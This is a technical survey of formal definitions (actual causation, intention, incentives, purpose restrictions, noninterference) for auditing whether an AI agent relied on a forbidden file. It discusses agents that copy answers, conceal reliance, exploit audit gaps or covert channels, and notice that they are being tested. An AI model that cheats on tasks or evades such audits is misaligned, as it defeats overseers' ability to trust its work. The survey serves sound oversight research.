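Setting S = 1 gives P = 1, Q = 0 and Y = 1. The switch position is a NESS-cause of the light being on because a chain runs from S = 1 through P = 1 to Y = 1. The same equations describe the agent that read a formula's name in the forbidden file and so applied the formula instead of running a simulation.

Beckers and Vennekens conclude that a cause has to make some difference, even if it makes none to whether the outcome occurs. Its absence must at least not play the same role. Leaving out their treatment of time, the definition has two conditions:

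- X = x NESS-causes Y = y in (M, u).
- For some alternative x′, X = x′ does not NESS-cause Y = y in the model where X is set to x′, written (M_{X←x′}, u).

If we set S to 0, Q becomes 1 and the light is still on. The chain now runs from S = 0 through Q = 1 to Y = 1, so the alternative value also produces the outcome. The second condition therefore fails, and the switch position is not a cause.

Beckers and Vennekens prove that an outcome depends on X, as the but-for test requires, exactly when X = x produces it and the alternative would have produced a different outcome. Their definition of causation weakens the second condition, requiring only that the alternative would not have produced the same outcome. Suppose an agent reads a file and a second source gives the same information. The agent would have succeeded without the file, but not reading it would have contributed nothing to that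 success, so reading the file meets the weaker condition.

The original definition also assigns a time to every event. An event can help produce an outcome only if the events in its sufficient set happened no later than the outcome. Beckers and Vennekens use this condition to rule out Billy's throw as a cause, since his rock reached the bottle's position after the bottle was gone. They object to Halpern and Pearl's equation, in which Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's doesn't, because Suzy doesn't affect the flight of Billy's rock. The timing condition should suit audits, since most logs have timestamps. If the agent opened the file after sending its answer, reading the file can't have produced the answer.

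The asymmetry condition is much less helpful when an agent reads the file and therefore skips the calculation (W = not R, Y = R or W). If it had not read the file, it would have calculated and succeeded. Not reading would therefore also have produced success, so reading is not a cause under this condition. Beckers and Vennekens accept the equivalent verdict for Suzy and Billy when Billy holds back because Suzy is throwing. They say the case has the same structure as a switch, and they think our intuitions differ only because we trust railway tracks more than Billy's aim. If Billy might have missed, we should add his accuracy to the model and leave its value open. Suzy's throw is then a cause, because without it Billy might have missed and the bottle might have survived.

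For a forbidden file, this would mean that copying counts as reliance only if the agent's own calculation might have gone wrong. If the agent were perfectly reliable, it could copy every answer from the file and still not count as relying on it. That was the main objection to the but-for test, and production was meant to avoid it. Beckers and Vennekens say that production answers "How?", dependence answers "What if?" and causation answers "Why?". A rule against using a file is mostly about how the agent got its answer, so their notion of production may suit it better than their notion of causation.

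### Comparing along a path

Beckers later came to see the verdict on backups as a defect. An example from Hitchcock prompted the change. A trainee assassin shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to shoot if the trainee loses nerve. The equations are Victim = Trainee or Supervisor, and Supervisor = not Trainee. The trainee's shot killed the victim. But the trainee's not firing would also have produced the death, by leading the supervisor to fire, so the asymmetry condition rules out the shot as a cause.

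Counterfactual NESS, or CNESS, compares the routes by which the two alternatives produce the outcome. A path p is the list of variables that a chain passes through on its way, and a subpath uses only variables from that list. X = x is a CNESS-cause of Y = y if:

- X = x NESS-causes Y = y along some path p in (M, u).
- For some x′, X = x′ does not NESS-cause Y = y along any subpath of p in (M_{X←x′}, u).

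The trainee's shot kills the victim directly, along a path with no intermediate variables. Had the trainee held fire, the victim would still have died, but through the supervisor, who is not on that path, so the shot is a cause. The reference to subpaths also means that an assassin's not shooting is not a cause. The chain from not shooting to the death runs through both bullets, while the chain from shooting would have run through the first bullet alone, which is a subpath.

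The agent that skips its calculation has the same equations as the trainee and the supervisor, so reading the file is now a cause of its success. The switch position is also a cause, because the influence runs through P when S = 1 but would run through Q, which is not on that path, if S = 0. Lee and Bareinboim point out that Beckers doesn't discuss this. Counting the switch position as a cause means that the agent that took only the name of a permitted formula from the file also relied on the file.

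CNESS does better than the Halpern–Pearl view on a variant of the loaded-gun case in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*. As before, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C shoots the prisoner, but this time C shoots only because B didn't. The prisoner would have lived if A had not loaded the gun and B had pulled the trigger, but neither change alone would have saved him. A's loading is therefore part of a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, even though B's gun was never fired. Now suppose that the agent that downloads the forbidden file but never enters the password does its own calculation only because it hasn't opened the file. If being part of a cause were enough for reliance, the agent would count as having relied on the file. Under CNESS, A's loading is not a cause, because the only sufficient set in which it is necessary also includes B's shot, which never happened.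 The agent likewise did not rely on the file, because it never entered the password.

### Agents that act at random

AI agents often choose at random, so an agent that calculates correctly once may fail the next time in the same situation. An ordinary causal model cannot represent this, since each equation returns exactly one value. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) lets an equation return a set of possible values. For an unreliable agent that skips its calculation, we could write W = 0 if R = 1, and W ∈ {0, 1} if R = 0.

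*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) defines an outcome as dependent on X if it *might* have been different had X been different. In symbols, (M, u, v) ⊨ ⟨X ← x′⟩ Y ≠ y, where v lists what actually happened and the angle brackets mean "in at least one possible result". Without the file, the unreliable agent might have failed, so its success depended on reading the file. The model doesn't need a separate variable for the agent's accuracy.

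To cover preemption, Beckers adds a way of simplifying models. We can remove an arrow between two variables if no other route connects them. The equation then allows any value it could have returned for some value of the removed variable. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if Y = y depends on it in some such simplification. In the Suzy and Billy model, we can remove the arrow from "Billy's rock hits" to "the bottle shatters". The bottle then shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle might not have shattered, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because in every simplification the shattering either doesn't depend on his throw or is no longer connected to it.

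Lee and Bareinboim object that the same move makes the switch a cause. If we remove the arrow from Q to Y, the light is on when P = 1 and may be on or off when P = 0. Setting S to 0 makes P = 0, so the light might have been off. The proof is correct, but Beckers might not be very troubled by it. Beckers derives the 2025 definition from an argument that causal claims are for communicating and learning causal models, and deliberately avoids starting from intuitions about examples. Someone enforcing a rule can't set examples aside so easily, because agents will behave in ways that resemble the examples.

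I think there is a bigger problem for audits.

Suppose an agent opens the file and then gives an answer that may be right or wrong by chance, with or without the file, so Y ∈ {0, 1} whatever the value of R. Suppose the answer is right. If R is an input to the random step, removing the file means drawing again, and the new answer might have been wrong, so reading the file was a cause of success. If R is not an input, the original draw stands, and reading the file was not a cause. Rerunning the agent to see which results are possible can't settle which model is correct, because both allow right and wrong answers with or without the file. Beckers makes the same point about a patient who might recover under either of two treatments. The definition also ignores probabilities, which Beckers leaves to future work, so a one-in-a-million chance of failing without the file counts as much as an even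 chance.

*Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) raises another doubt: it is unclear how Beckers's models could represent various aspects of systems that change through a series of actions. An agent's log records such a series.

### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's own definition, from May 2026, is an attempt to reject switches without rejecting Suzy's throw. It combines dependence and production. X = x is a cause of Y = y if there are an alternative value x′ and a set of witness variables Z, with values z′, that meet three conditions:

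- **Dependence.** Changing X and Z together changes the outcome, [X ← x′, Z ← z′] Y ≠ y, and no smaller group of these variables can change it.
- **Production.** A path of arrows leads from X to Y, avoiding Z. Every intermediate variable on it changes value under [X ← x′, Z ← z′] and is itself a cause of Y = y. A direct arrow from X to Y passes automatically.
- **Asymmetry.** In the model where X is set to x′, the value x′ does not itself meet the dependence and production conditions for Y = y.

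A variable V can be in the witness set Z only if changing X alone would leave V at its actual value v, so that [X ← x′] V = v. Unlike in the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, witnesses can take values they never had, so each of two agreeing sources is a cause by itself.

Setting S to 0 changes both P and Q, so the limit prevents either from being a witness. With no witnesses, the light stays on, so the dependence condition fails and the switch does not count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl do count the switch as a cause, because they hold Q at 0 while moving the switch to the position that would turn Q on.

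Suzy's throw satisfies the definition. If she doesn't throw, "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits" both change, but Billy's throw doesn't, so his throw can be a witness. If neither of them throws, the bottle survives, and both changes are needed to save it. The path from Suzy's throw to the bottle runs through "Suzy's rock hits", which changes and is itself a cause. The asymmetry condition holds because, starting from a situation where Suzy doesn't throw, making her throw can't save the bottle. Billy's throw fails the production condition because its only path runs through "Billy's rock hits", which was 0 and stays 0 if he doesn't throw.

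Lee and Bareinboim say that, to their knowledge, this is the first definition in standard causal models to handle both switches and preemption. Their claim holds for their main examples, but the table includes three further cases. For the last two, the verdicts under their definition come from applying its conditions to cases already described.

| Candidate cause | NESS with chains | Beckers and Vennekens, without timing | CNESS | Lee and Bareinboim |
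|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the two-circuit switch | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Suzy's throw, when Billy also throws | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trainee's shot, with the supervisor as backup | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Henchman's shot, fired because the leader fires | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loading B's gun, when C shoots because B doesn't | No | No | No | Yes |

Lee and Bareinboim acknowledge that the trainee's act does not count as a cause of the death when the supervisor is a backup who acts only if the trainee doesn't. The supervisor's behaviour changes when the trainee's does, so it can't be a witness, and the victim dies either way. This has a strange consequence for a forbidden file. An agent that finishes its calculation and then copies from the file has relied on the file, but an agent that copies without calculating has not, provided it would have calculated otherwise.

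They offer two remedies. One is to include in the outcome whose throw broke the bottle or, in our case, which source the answer came from. This works, but the but-for test also works with that outcome. The other is based on a legal doctrine under which a voluntary act by someone else breaks a causal chain. We treat the backup's decision as a free choice, cut its connection to the candidate cause and hold it at its actual value. That makes some sense when the backup is Billy or the supervisor, but it is harder to justify when the backup is the same agent deciding whether to do its own work.

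The henchman's shot does not count as a cause because of the requirement that no smaller group of variables can change the outcome. Changing the leader's shot is enough, as under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, so the agent with a fixed habit of reading the file after each calculation again does not count as relying on it. In the gun case, the same requirement makes loading the unfired gun count as a cause. Only changing A's loading and B's decision together saves the prisoner, so the pair is minimal and the loading meets all three conditions. CNESS avoids both results. It looks like the better of the two definitions for a prohibition, unless the rule-writer is sure that switches between permitted methods should not count.

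### What the 2026 definition leaves open

The definition applies only to single variables, and Lee and Bareinboim leave joint causes to future work. A rule might allow an agent to use either of two files but forbid combining them. Deciding whether the agent broke that rule would mean deciding whether the two files were a joint cause of the result.

The production condition also needs clearer wording. As written, each intermediate variable must be a cause with the same witness as X. But in one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, a captain orders two riflemen to fire, and either shot would kill. The captain's order is a cause with no witness, while each rifleman's shot is a cause only if we suppose the other didn't fire. If we followed the wording strictly, the captain's order would not be a cause. Lee and Bareinboim let the riflemen have their own witness, and their algorithm does the same.

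They also leave open whether verdicts survive when someone adds variables to a model without changing how the existing ones depend on each other, and at least one verdict does not. Take the agent that has finished its calculation but delivers the file's answer, with FR = R, FW = W and not R, and Y = FR or FW. Reading the file is a cause of success, much as Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering. Now add a variable F for whether the file's answer is correct, which it is, so that FR = R and F. If the agent doesn't read the file, we can make it fail by having it read the file and making the file wrong, and neither change is enough alone. *Not reading* now meets the dependence and production conditions, so the asymmetry condition fails and reading the file is no longer a cause. The file's correctness is still a cause, because the agent would have delivered a wrong answer if the file had been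 wrong. An auditor using this definition would therefore do better to test whether the file's content was a cause than whether reading it was.

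## The purpose view: the agent acted in order to use X

On the purpose view, an agent relies on X if it acts in order to use X, even if the plan fails. Coming across X by accident is not reliance. Suppose one agent opens a folder to correct a date, and a preview pane shows it the answer in a forbidden file. A second agent searches for the forbidden file, opens it and finds it blank. Only the first agent got anything from the file, so under a definition based on what the file contributed, only the first could have relied on it. Many people who write rules would worry more about the second agent, which was trying to use the file.

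This view needs a definition of acting in order to do something. AI safety researchers have defined intention in causal models, and computer security researchers have defined using information for a purpose, mainly to enforce privacy policies. Applying either definition to a forbidden file goes beyond the original work.

### Intending an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some alternative action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed anyway. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to collect the insurance, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he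 would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

The agent with the preview pane is in Bob's position. Even if it were certain to see the answer some other way, it would still open the folder to correct the date. The agent that searched for the file would have had no reason to do so if it already had the answer.

The formal definition uses a structural causal influence model, which is a causal model that marks some variables as the agent's decision and its utility. The decision has no equation until the agent supplies one, called a policy, which chooses the decision on the basis of what the agent observes. The model also gives each context a probability, so every policy has an expected utility. Let π be the agent's policy and π̂ an alternative from a reference set of policies it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome O in a context e if there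 is a set G of guaranteed outcomes, including O, for which

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with the outcomes in G fixed as they are under π]

and no smaller set would do. Each outcome in G comes with a set of contexts in which we guarantee it, which must also be as small as possible, and e must be one of the contexts for O.

The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the alternative also brought about G. If the right side is at least as large, the agent preferred π because of the outcomes in G. G can contain several outcomes because an agent may have several reasons, none sufficient alone. The contexts matter because an outcome can be intentional on one occasion and lucky on another. Ward and colleagues describe a spy who signals submarines to lead them into a minefield. If the signal doesn't arrive and a submarine enters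 the minefield by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause that.

We can apply the definition to an agent that chooses between reading the forbidden file and calculating. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10, calculating subtracts 4 from that value, and both methods always work. Reading is then worth 10 and calculating 6. As before, Y is 1 if the agent succeeds and W is 1 if it calculates.

| Guaranteed outcome | Value of choosing to calculate |
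|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| Correct answer (Y = 1) | 6 |
| No calculation takes place (W = 0) | 0 |
| Both | 10 |

In the third row, the agent chooses to calculate but no calculation takes place, so it has no answer. Only the combination in the last row makes calculating as good as reading the file. The agent therefore read the file to get a correct answer without working for it, which seems the right description of someone who cheats to save effort. The definition gives the same result for a more capable agent, as long as calculating takes it some effort. If calculating took no effort, the agent would have no reason to prefer the file, and the definition would not count its success as intentional.

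### The link to actual causation

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. They use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation. The theorem assumes that there is only one decision and that each variable has its own independent background variable. Since the model represents the agent's beliefs, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the decision caused anything in reality. The theorem is also about the decision rather than the file, so to apply it to the file we have to choose an outcome such as "the agent has the file's answer".

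The proof's conclusion is stronger than it should be. The proof holds nothing fixed, and its reasoning is that the outcome must have been different under the alternative policy, because otherwise guaranteeing it would have been unnecessary. That would make every intended outcome depend on the decision in the but-for sense. Ward and colleagues infer that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome that would have been the same whatever the agent did.

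The agent in the table is a counterexample to the claim that intention implies but-for causation. It would have succeeded whichever method it chose, yet Y = 1 belongs to the smallest set of guaranteed outcomes. This is because choosing to calculate no longer produces an answer once we fix W at 0, so we have to guarantee success separately. The theorem still holds, because the modified Halpern–Pearl definition lets us hold W at its actual value of 0, and success then depends on the decision to read. Intention therefore implies causation with other facts held fixed. This helps anyone enforcing a prohibition, since an agent that could have calculated the answer can still have read the file in order to succeed.

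### An earlier definition of intention

Ward and colleagues build on the definitions in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). An agent intends an action if it has at least one other option and none has a higher expected utility. It intends to affect a variable if the variable belongs to a minimal set of variables for which guaranteeing their values would make some other action at least as good. It intends to bring about a particular value of that variable if it considers the value possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility.

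One of their examples shows why we need sets of variables. Louis plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail costs him 200. If we add a 10% chance of jail, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If only one of them were going to die anyway, not planting it would be worth 50, so Louis would still plant it. Not planting it becomes the better choice, at 100, only if both were going to die anyway. If we considered one death at a time, we would have to conclude that Louis intended neither.

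The third definition is the weakest. It correctly implies that a surgeon who operates on a dying patient intends the patient to survive, which is the best possible outcome, and does not intend the patient to die. But if an agent opens a file that may contain a full solution or only a hint, and it finds the hint and uses it, the definition implies that the agent intended to get the full solution but not the hint. Ward and colleagues give a similar example of a recommendation algorithm that earns most when the user falls asleep with the app running. The third definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to fall asleep, although it cannot affect whether this happens, and that it does not intend the user to watch what it recommends. Their own definition avoids both results because it is based on the outcomes that gave the agent a reason to act, which need not be the best ones.

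Both definitions require a reference set of alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is having no job, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job at the same pay. Similarly, our agent read the file in order to succeed if the alternative was doing nothing, and in order to succeed without the work of calculating if the alternative was to calculate.

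### Using information for a purpose

An agent can only intend outcomes that come after its decision. The agent with the preview pane did not open the folder to get the answer, but it may then have copied the answer it saw. The file's content was already there when the agent chose what to deliver, so it could not be an outcome of that choice. We need to know whether the agent drew on the content in making the choice.

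Privacy policies raise the same problem, such as when a company promises not to use customers' emails for marketing. Tschantz, Datta and Wing argue in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose. Their *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013) extends this to information, which an agent uses for a purpose if the agent draws on it while planning for that purpose.

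This account treats using information as noticing a distinction. It models how an agent would plan without the forbidden information by merging all observations in the agent's decision problem that differ only in that information. The agent can then learn that it made one of the merged observations, but not which one. An agent that ignored the information would follow the best plan for this merged problem.

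Their main example is an advertising network that must not use a visitor's gender for marketing. Half the visitors are women. Ad 1 is worth 9 with women and 3 with men, ad 3 is worth 3 with women and 9 with men, and ad 2 is worth 7 with everyone. The network can look up a visitor's gender before showing an ad, but this takes one step, and a reward that comes one step later counts only 0.9 times as much. If the database always has the visitor's gender, the plans have these values:

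| Plan | Using gender | Ignoring gender |
|---|---|---|
| Look up gender, then show the matching ad | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | Not possible |
| Show ad 2 immediately | 7 | 7 |
| Look up gender, then show ad 2 | 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Show ad 1 or ad 3 immediately | (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 | 6 |

A network allowed to use gender would look it up, and one that ignored gender would show everyone ad 2. If the database has entries for only a share p of visitors, looking up gender is worth 6.3 + 1.8p, which is more than 7 when p is above about 0.39.

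Tschantz and colleagues give two definitions of obeying the rule. The stricter one requires the agent to choose its plan by solving the merged problem. Nobody can observe that from outside, so the weaker definition requires only that the agent's actions match some best plan for the merged problem. Their audit algorithm flags any logged action that is worth less than the best one available. Here it would flag the lookup, since 6.3 is less than 7. If the network had to look up the record for some other reason, the algorithm would flag a later choice of ad 1, because without gender ad 1 is worth 6 and ad 2 is worth 7. A flag doesn't prove that the agent used the information, because the agent may have had another purpose or a different model of its situation, or may have planned badly.

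The same method works on the agent that chose between reading and calculating. Suppose a guess has a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If we merge all the file's possible contents, calculating is worth 6 and guessing is worth 1, so an agent that ignored the file would calculate. If the log shows a correct answer and no calculation, the algorithm flags the case. The auditor needs to know what the best choice would have been without the file's content, but not what this agent would have done.

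An agent that does the calculation and then copies an identical answer from the file passes the weaker test. Tschantz and colleagues describe a similar gap. If there are two equally good versions of ad 2 and the network has to look up the record anyway, it can show one version to women and the other to men. Both choices match a best plan, so the network passes even though it has used gender. They reply that choosing the version by gender can't make the marketing more effective, so the network must be using gender for some other purpose. That reply is reasonable for a rule about marketing, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted the agent not to use the file at all.

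### Accidents, failures and mistaken beliefs

Tschantz and colleagues tested whether people judge purpose by plans or by results. They analysed 187 people's answers about a hospital that may share patients' records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the case worker wanted only to cut costs and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had broken the rule and 24% said the case worker had obeyed it. The scenarios stated the case worker's plan, which may have encouraged people to think about plans. They also concerned a rule about permitted purposes, and people might judge a ban on using a source differently. Still, the answers fit the purpose view much better than the view that only results count. *A Declarative Framework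 for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) takes another approach, which includes checking whether the stated purpose can be achieved.

Failed attempts are a little awkward for Ward and colleagues' definition, because an agent can't intentionally cause an outcome that didn't occur. Suppose the agent that found a blank file had thought the file was as likely to contain the answer as to be blank. In the contexts where the file contains the answer, the agent intentionally gets the answer by opening it. Since the file was actually blank, an auditor can recognise the attempt only by considering the contexts that the agent thought possible, not just the actual one.

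Mistaken beliefs can also excuse an agent. In an example that both papers on intention discuss, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. Similarly, the agent that reads a log without knowing that it contains a copy of the forbidden file does not intend to use the file. It means to use the log, but its model of the world does not connect the log to the file.

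Under the purpose view, an agent benefits from ignorance, since it can't intend to use the forbidden file if it never checks where its information comes from. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face a similar problem when they define blameworthiness. If a doctor doesn't read a warning about a drug and a patient dies, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge the doctor by what the doctor would have believed after reading it. An auditor could do the same for an agent that should have recognised the file's content.

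The purpose view also leaves out foreseen side effects. If the agent knew that the preview pane would show it the answer but opened the folder only to correct the date, it did not intend to see the answer, just as Bob did not intend to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent. Some legal rules also cover indirect intent, which includes side effects that the person was almost certain would happen. A rule about confidential files might well need to cover indirect intent too.

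### Why an incentive is not enough

If we don't know an agent's reasons, we might look at what its objective gives it reason to do. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines two kinds of incentive in influence models with a single decision. One of them, a response incentive on X, exists if every optimal policy responds to X. A policy responds to X if some intervention on X would change the decision in at least one context.

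In one example, a university trains a model to predict students' grades. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the student's grades, while gender affects neither. If the model takes high school and gender as inputs, it can have a response incentive on race, through the school, but not on gender. Without a response incentive on gender, at least one optimal policy ignores it, but other optimal policies may use it.

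The second kind, an instrumental control incentive, concerns what the agent can influence. Let U_{X_d} be the agent's utility if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while the decision stayed the same. There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, E[U_{X_d}] differs from E[U] for some d, given what the agent observes. An algorithm that earns utility from clicks may have a control incentive on users' opinions, because changing them could produce more clicks. Response incentives are therefore relevant to rules against using a source, and control incentives to rules against using a means, such as manipulating people. Ward and colleagues show that intention and control incentives both require the same path of arrows in a diagram, from the decision through X to utility. Such a path shows that an incentive exists under some equations, but not necessarily under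 the actual ones. Designers can try to remove unwanted incentives, for example with path-specific objectives, which exclude effects that pass through a given variable.

Suppose our agent sees the file's content and can either deliver it or calculate with a penalty of 4. Every optimal policy delivers the content, so there is a response incentive on the content. But an agent that obeys the rule will calculate anyway, so we can't infer from the incentive what that agent did. If calculating carries no penalty, always calculating is also optimal and the incentive disappears, even though an agent that copies every answer still behaves optimally. Suppose instead that calculating is impossible, but the agent also sees a permitted source that always gives the right answer. Neither source has a response incentive, because an optimal policy can ignore either one, though not both. The but-for test has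 the same problem when sources agree.

Even if we knew the agent's policy, we would not know what the agent did on a particular occasion. An agent that consults the file only for hard problems has a policy that responds to the file, but it may have solved this problem without consulting it.

### Agents whose goals are unknown

A log often fits more than one purpose. Tschantz and colleagues describe a physician who sends some patients' X-rays to a private practice that the physician owns. In their model, the physician can make a diagnosis directly from 90% of X-rays. For the other 10%, the practice's test has an 80% chance of leading to a diagnosis. Sending one of those 10% serves both treatment and profit, so we can't tell from the log which the physician had in mind. Treatment can't explain sending any of the rest, because the test would only delay it. Records of more patients might therefore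 help, since a physician who cared only about profit would also have sent the X-rays that could be diagnosed directly.

If we can rerun the agent, we can instead use Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition of intention, which doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. We guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller set of guarantees would have changed it, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that this definition agrees with their first one if the agent behaves optimally under every intervention and changes its policy only for a strict gain. To find out why an agent opened a forbidden file, we could give it the answer in advance and see whether it still opens the file.

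Ward and colleagues apply the idea to CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it kept running to the end, so collecting the coin was not its reason for going there, or at least not a sufficient one. An agent that had trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once it was certain to get the coin. Ward and colleagues did not check every possible set of guaranteed outcomes, which they say is infeasible.

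Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to seek emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help. In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped giving hints once the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. They show only single exchanges and report no rates, so we can't tell how consistently GPT-4 behaves this way.

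The test can go wrong. In one case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Read literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it made harmlessness weigh more heavily against helpfulness. Giving an agent the answer in advance could have similar side effects. If the agent then leaves the forbidden file alone, this may be because it no longer needs the answer or because it has guessed that someone is testing it.

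## The information-flow view: any influence from X counts

Some employers want the forbidden file to have had no effect on an agent's work, regardless of why the agent succeeded or what it was trying to do. Computer security researchers have studied requirements like this since the 1970s, mostly to keep secrets. A system has the property called noninterference if changing a secret can never change what an outsider sees, which means the outsider can't learn the secret by watching.

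To apply the information-flow view to a prohibition, we treat the forbidden file as the secret and the agent's work as what the outsider sees. A rule against using a file is a kind of integrity rule. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that confidentiality rules stop information from reaching the wrong places, integrity rules stop it from coming from the wrong sources, and controls on information flow can enforce both.

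### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, states it for a machine that starts in a state s₀ and changes state as it receives actions. Each action belongs to a domain, such as a group of users, and returns an output. A policy lists which domains may affect which others. If α is a sequence of actions, purge(α, v) is what remains after we delete every action by a domain that must not affect v. The machine is secure if, for every sequence α and every action a,

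output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α, dom(a))), a)

Here run(s₀, α) is the state the machine reaches after α, and dom(a) is the domain that performs a. The left side is the output that domain gets if it performs a after everything in α has happened. The right side is the output it would get if the domains that must not affect it had done nothing.

Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives a simpler version for programs. We label each variable high (secret) or low (public). A program satisfies noninterference if any two runs that start with the same low values end with the same low values, provided both finish. For our agent, the file's content is high, while the task, the permitted sources and the delivered answer are low.

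We can also write this in terms of causal models. Let Y_x(u) be the value of Y in context u when we set X to x. Noninterference from X to Y then requires

Y_x(u) = Y_x′(u) for every context u and all values x and x′.

The but-for test uses the same comparison, but only in the actual context and only starting from the actual value of X. If the agent that consults the forbidden file only for hard problems got an easy problem today, the file's content was not a cause of today's answer under any of the definitions of actual cause. But the agent still violates noninterference, because different content would have changed its answer to a hard problem. An employer might reasonably refuse to use such an agent, but it would be odd to say that the agent broke the rule today. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that confidentiality is a property of all of a program's possible runs, so a record of one run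 can't establish it.

Noninterference also specifies which changes to X to consider, namely all of them. The agent that copies the file's contents unless the file is blank therefore fails the test, because the file could have held a wrong answer.

The information-flow view leaves open which effects matter. Suppose an agent skips its calculation because it has read the answer in a file, but would have succeeded without reading it. If X is the act of reading and the observed output Y is success, this agent satisfies noninterference even though it copied its answer. It violates noninterference if X is the file's content and that content could have been wrong, or if Y includes how the agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. "Any influence counts" therefore means any influence on the outputs someone has chosen to observe.

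### Explicit and implicit flows

A program that runs "leak = secret" copies the secret directly. Smith takes this example from the work of the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who called it an explicit flow. Information can also move without any copying, as in this program:

```
leak = 0
if secret is odd, then leak = 1
```

When the program finishes, the value of "leak" shows whether the secret is odd. This is an implicit flow because the information travels through the choice of which instructions to run.

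Implicit flows are hard to catch by watching a program run. If we flag every assignment that the program makes only because of a test on the secret, we catch the leak when the secret is odd. When it is even, the program never reaches the assignment, so we flag nothing, but anyone who sees that "leak" is 0 can still infer that the secret is even.

Suppose an agent calculates an answer, opens the forbidden file, and changes its answer only if the one in the file differs. If the two match, the agent gives its original answer. Nothing passed from the file to the answer, but the agent used the file to check its work and would have answered differently if the file had contained a different answer.

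Sabelfeld and Myers recommend checking the program before it runs. If a branch depends on a secret, the checker treats everything inside it as secret and rejects any assignment to a public variable there. The restriction ends once the branches rejoin, because the program reaches that point either way. Researchers have proved that programs that pass this kind of check satisfy noninterference. However, the checker also rejects some programs that reveal nothing, such as "if secret is odd, then leak = 1, otherwise leak = 1".

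A monitor that observes only one run can't determine what the other branch would have done, so to be safe it has to keep the secret label in force for the rest of the run. Sabelfeld and Myers call the result label creep, in which more and more data is labeled secret until the labels are too strict to be useful.

### Covert channels

Information can also escape through mechanisms that nobody built to carry it. Sabelfeld and Myers, following the computer scientist Butler Lampson, call these covert channels. A secret may affect how long a program takes, whether it finishes, how often it gives each result, or how much memory or power it uses. Smith describes a program that appears to do the same amount of work whatever the secret is. On one machine, it took twice as long when the secret was 0 because of how the processor stored recently used data.

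That program could satisfy Smith's definition of noninterference, which ignores running time. Sabelfeld and Myers conclude that a system protects a secret only relative to a model of what observers can see. Someone guarding a secret will usually want that model to include as much as possible, but someone enforcing a rule against using a file might not. If opening the file only wakes a disk and speeds up the agent's own calculation, a test that included timing would find a violation, even though the person who wrote the rule was probably worried about copying.

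### What an outside tester can conclude

Checking a program in advance requires access to its code. Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, studied what someone without access can find out, using the example of how Google chose advertisements for visitors to websites. They prove that information can flow from a system's high inputs to its low outputs exactly when the high inputs have a causal effect on those outputs, for some fixed setting of the low inputs. They use Pearl's notion of effect, in which X affects Y given Z = z if there are two values x₁ and x₂ for which

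the distribution of Y under [X ← x₁, Z ← z] differs from its distribution under [X ← x₂, Z ← z].

Earlier researchers had also connected information flow with causation. McLean, in *Security Models and Information Flow*, called the proper treatment of causal factors in such models "very tricky". The equivalence that Tschantz and colleagues prove means that an ordinary randomised experiment can test for information flow.

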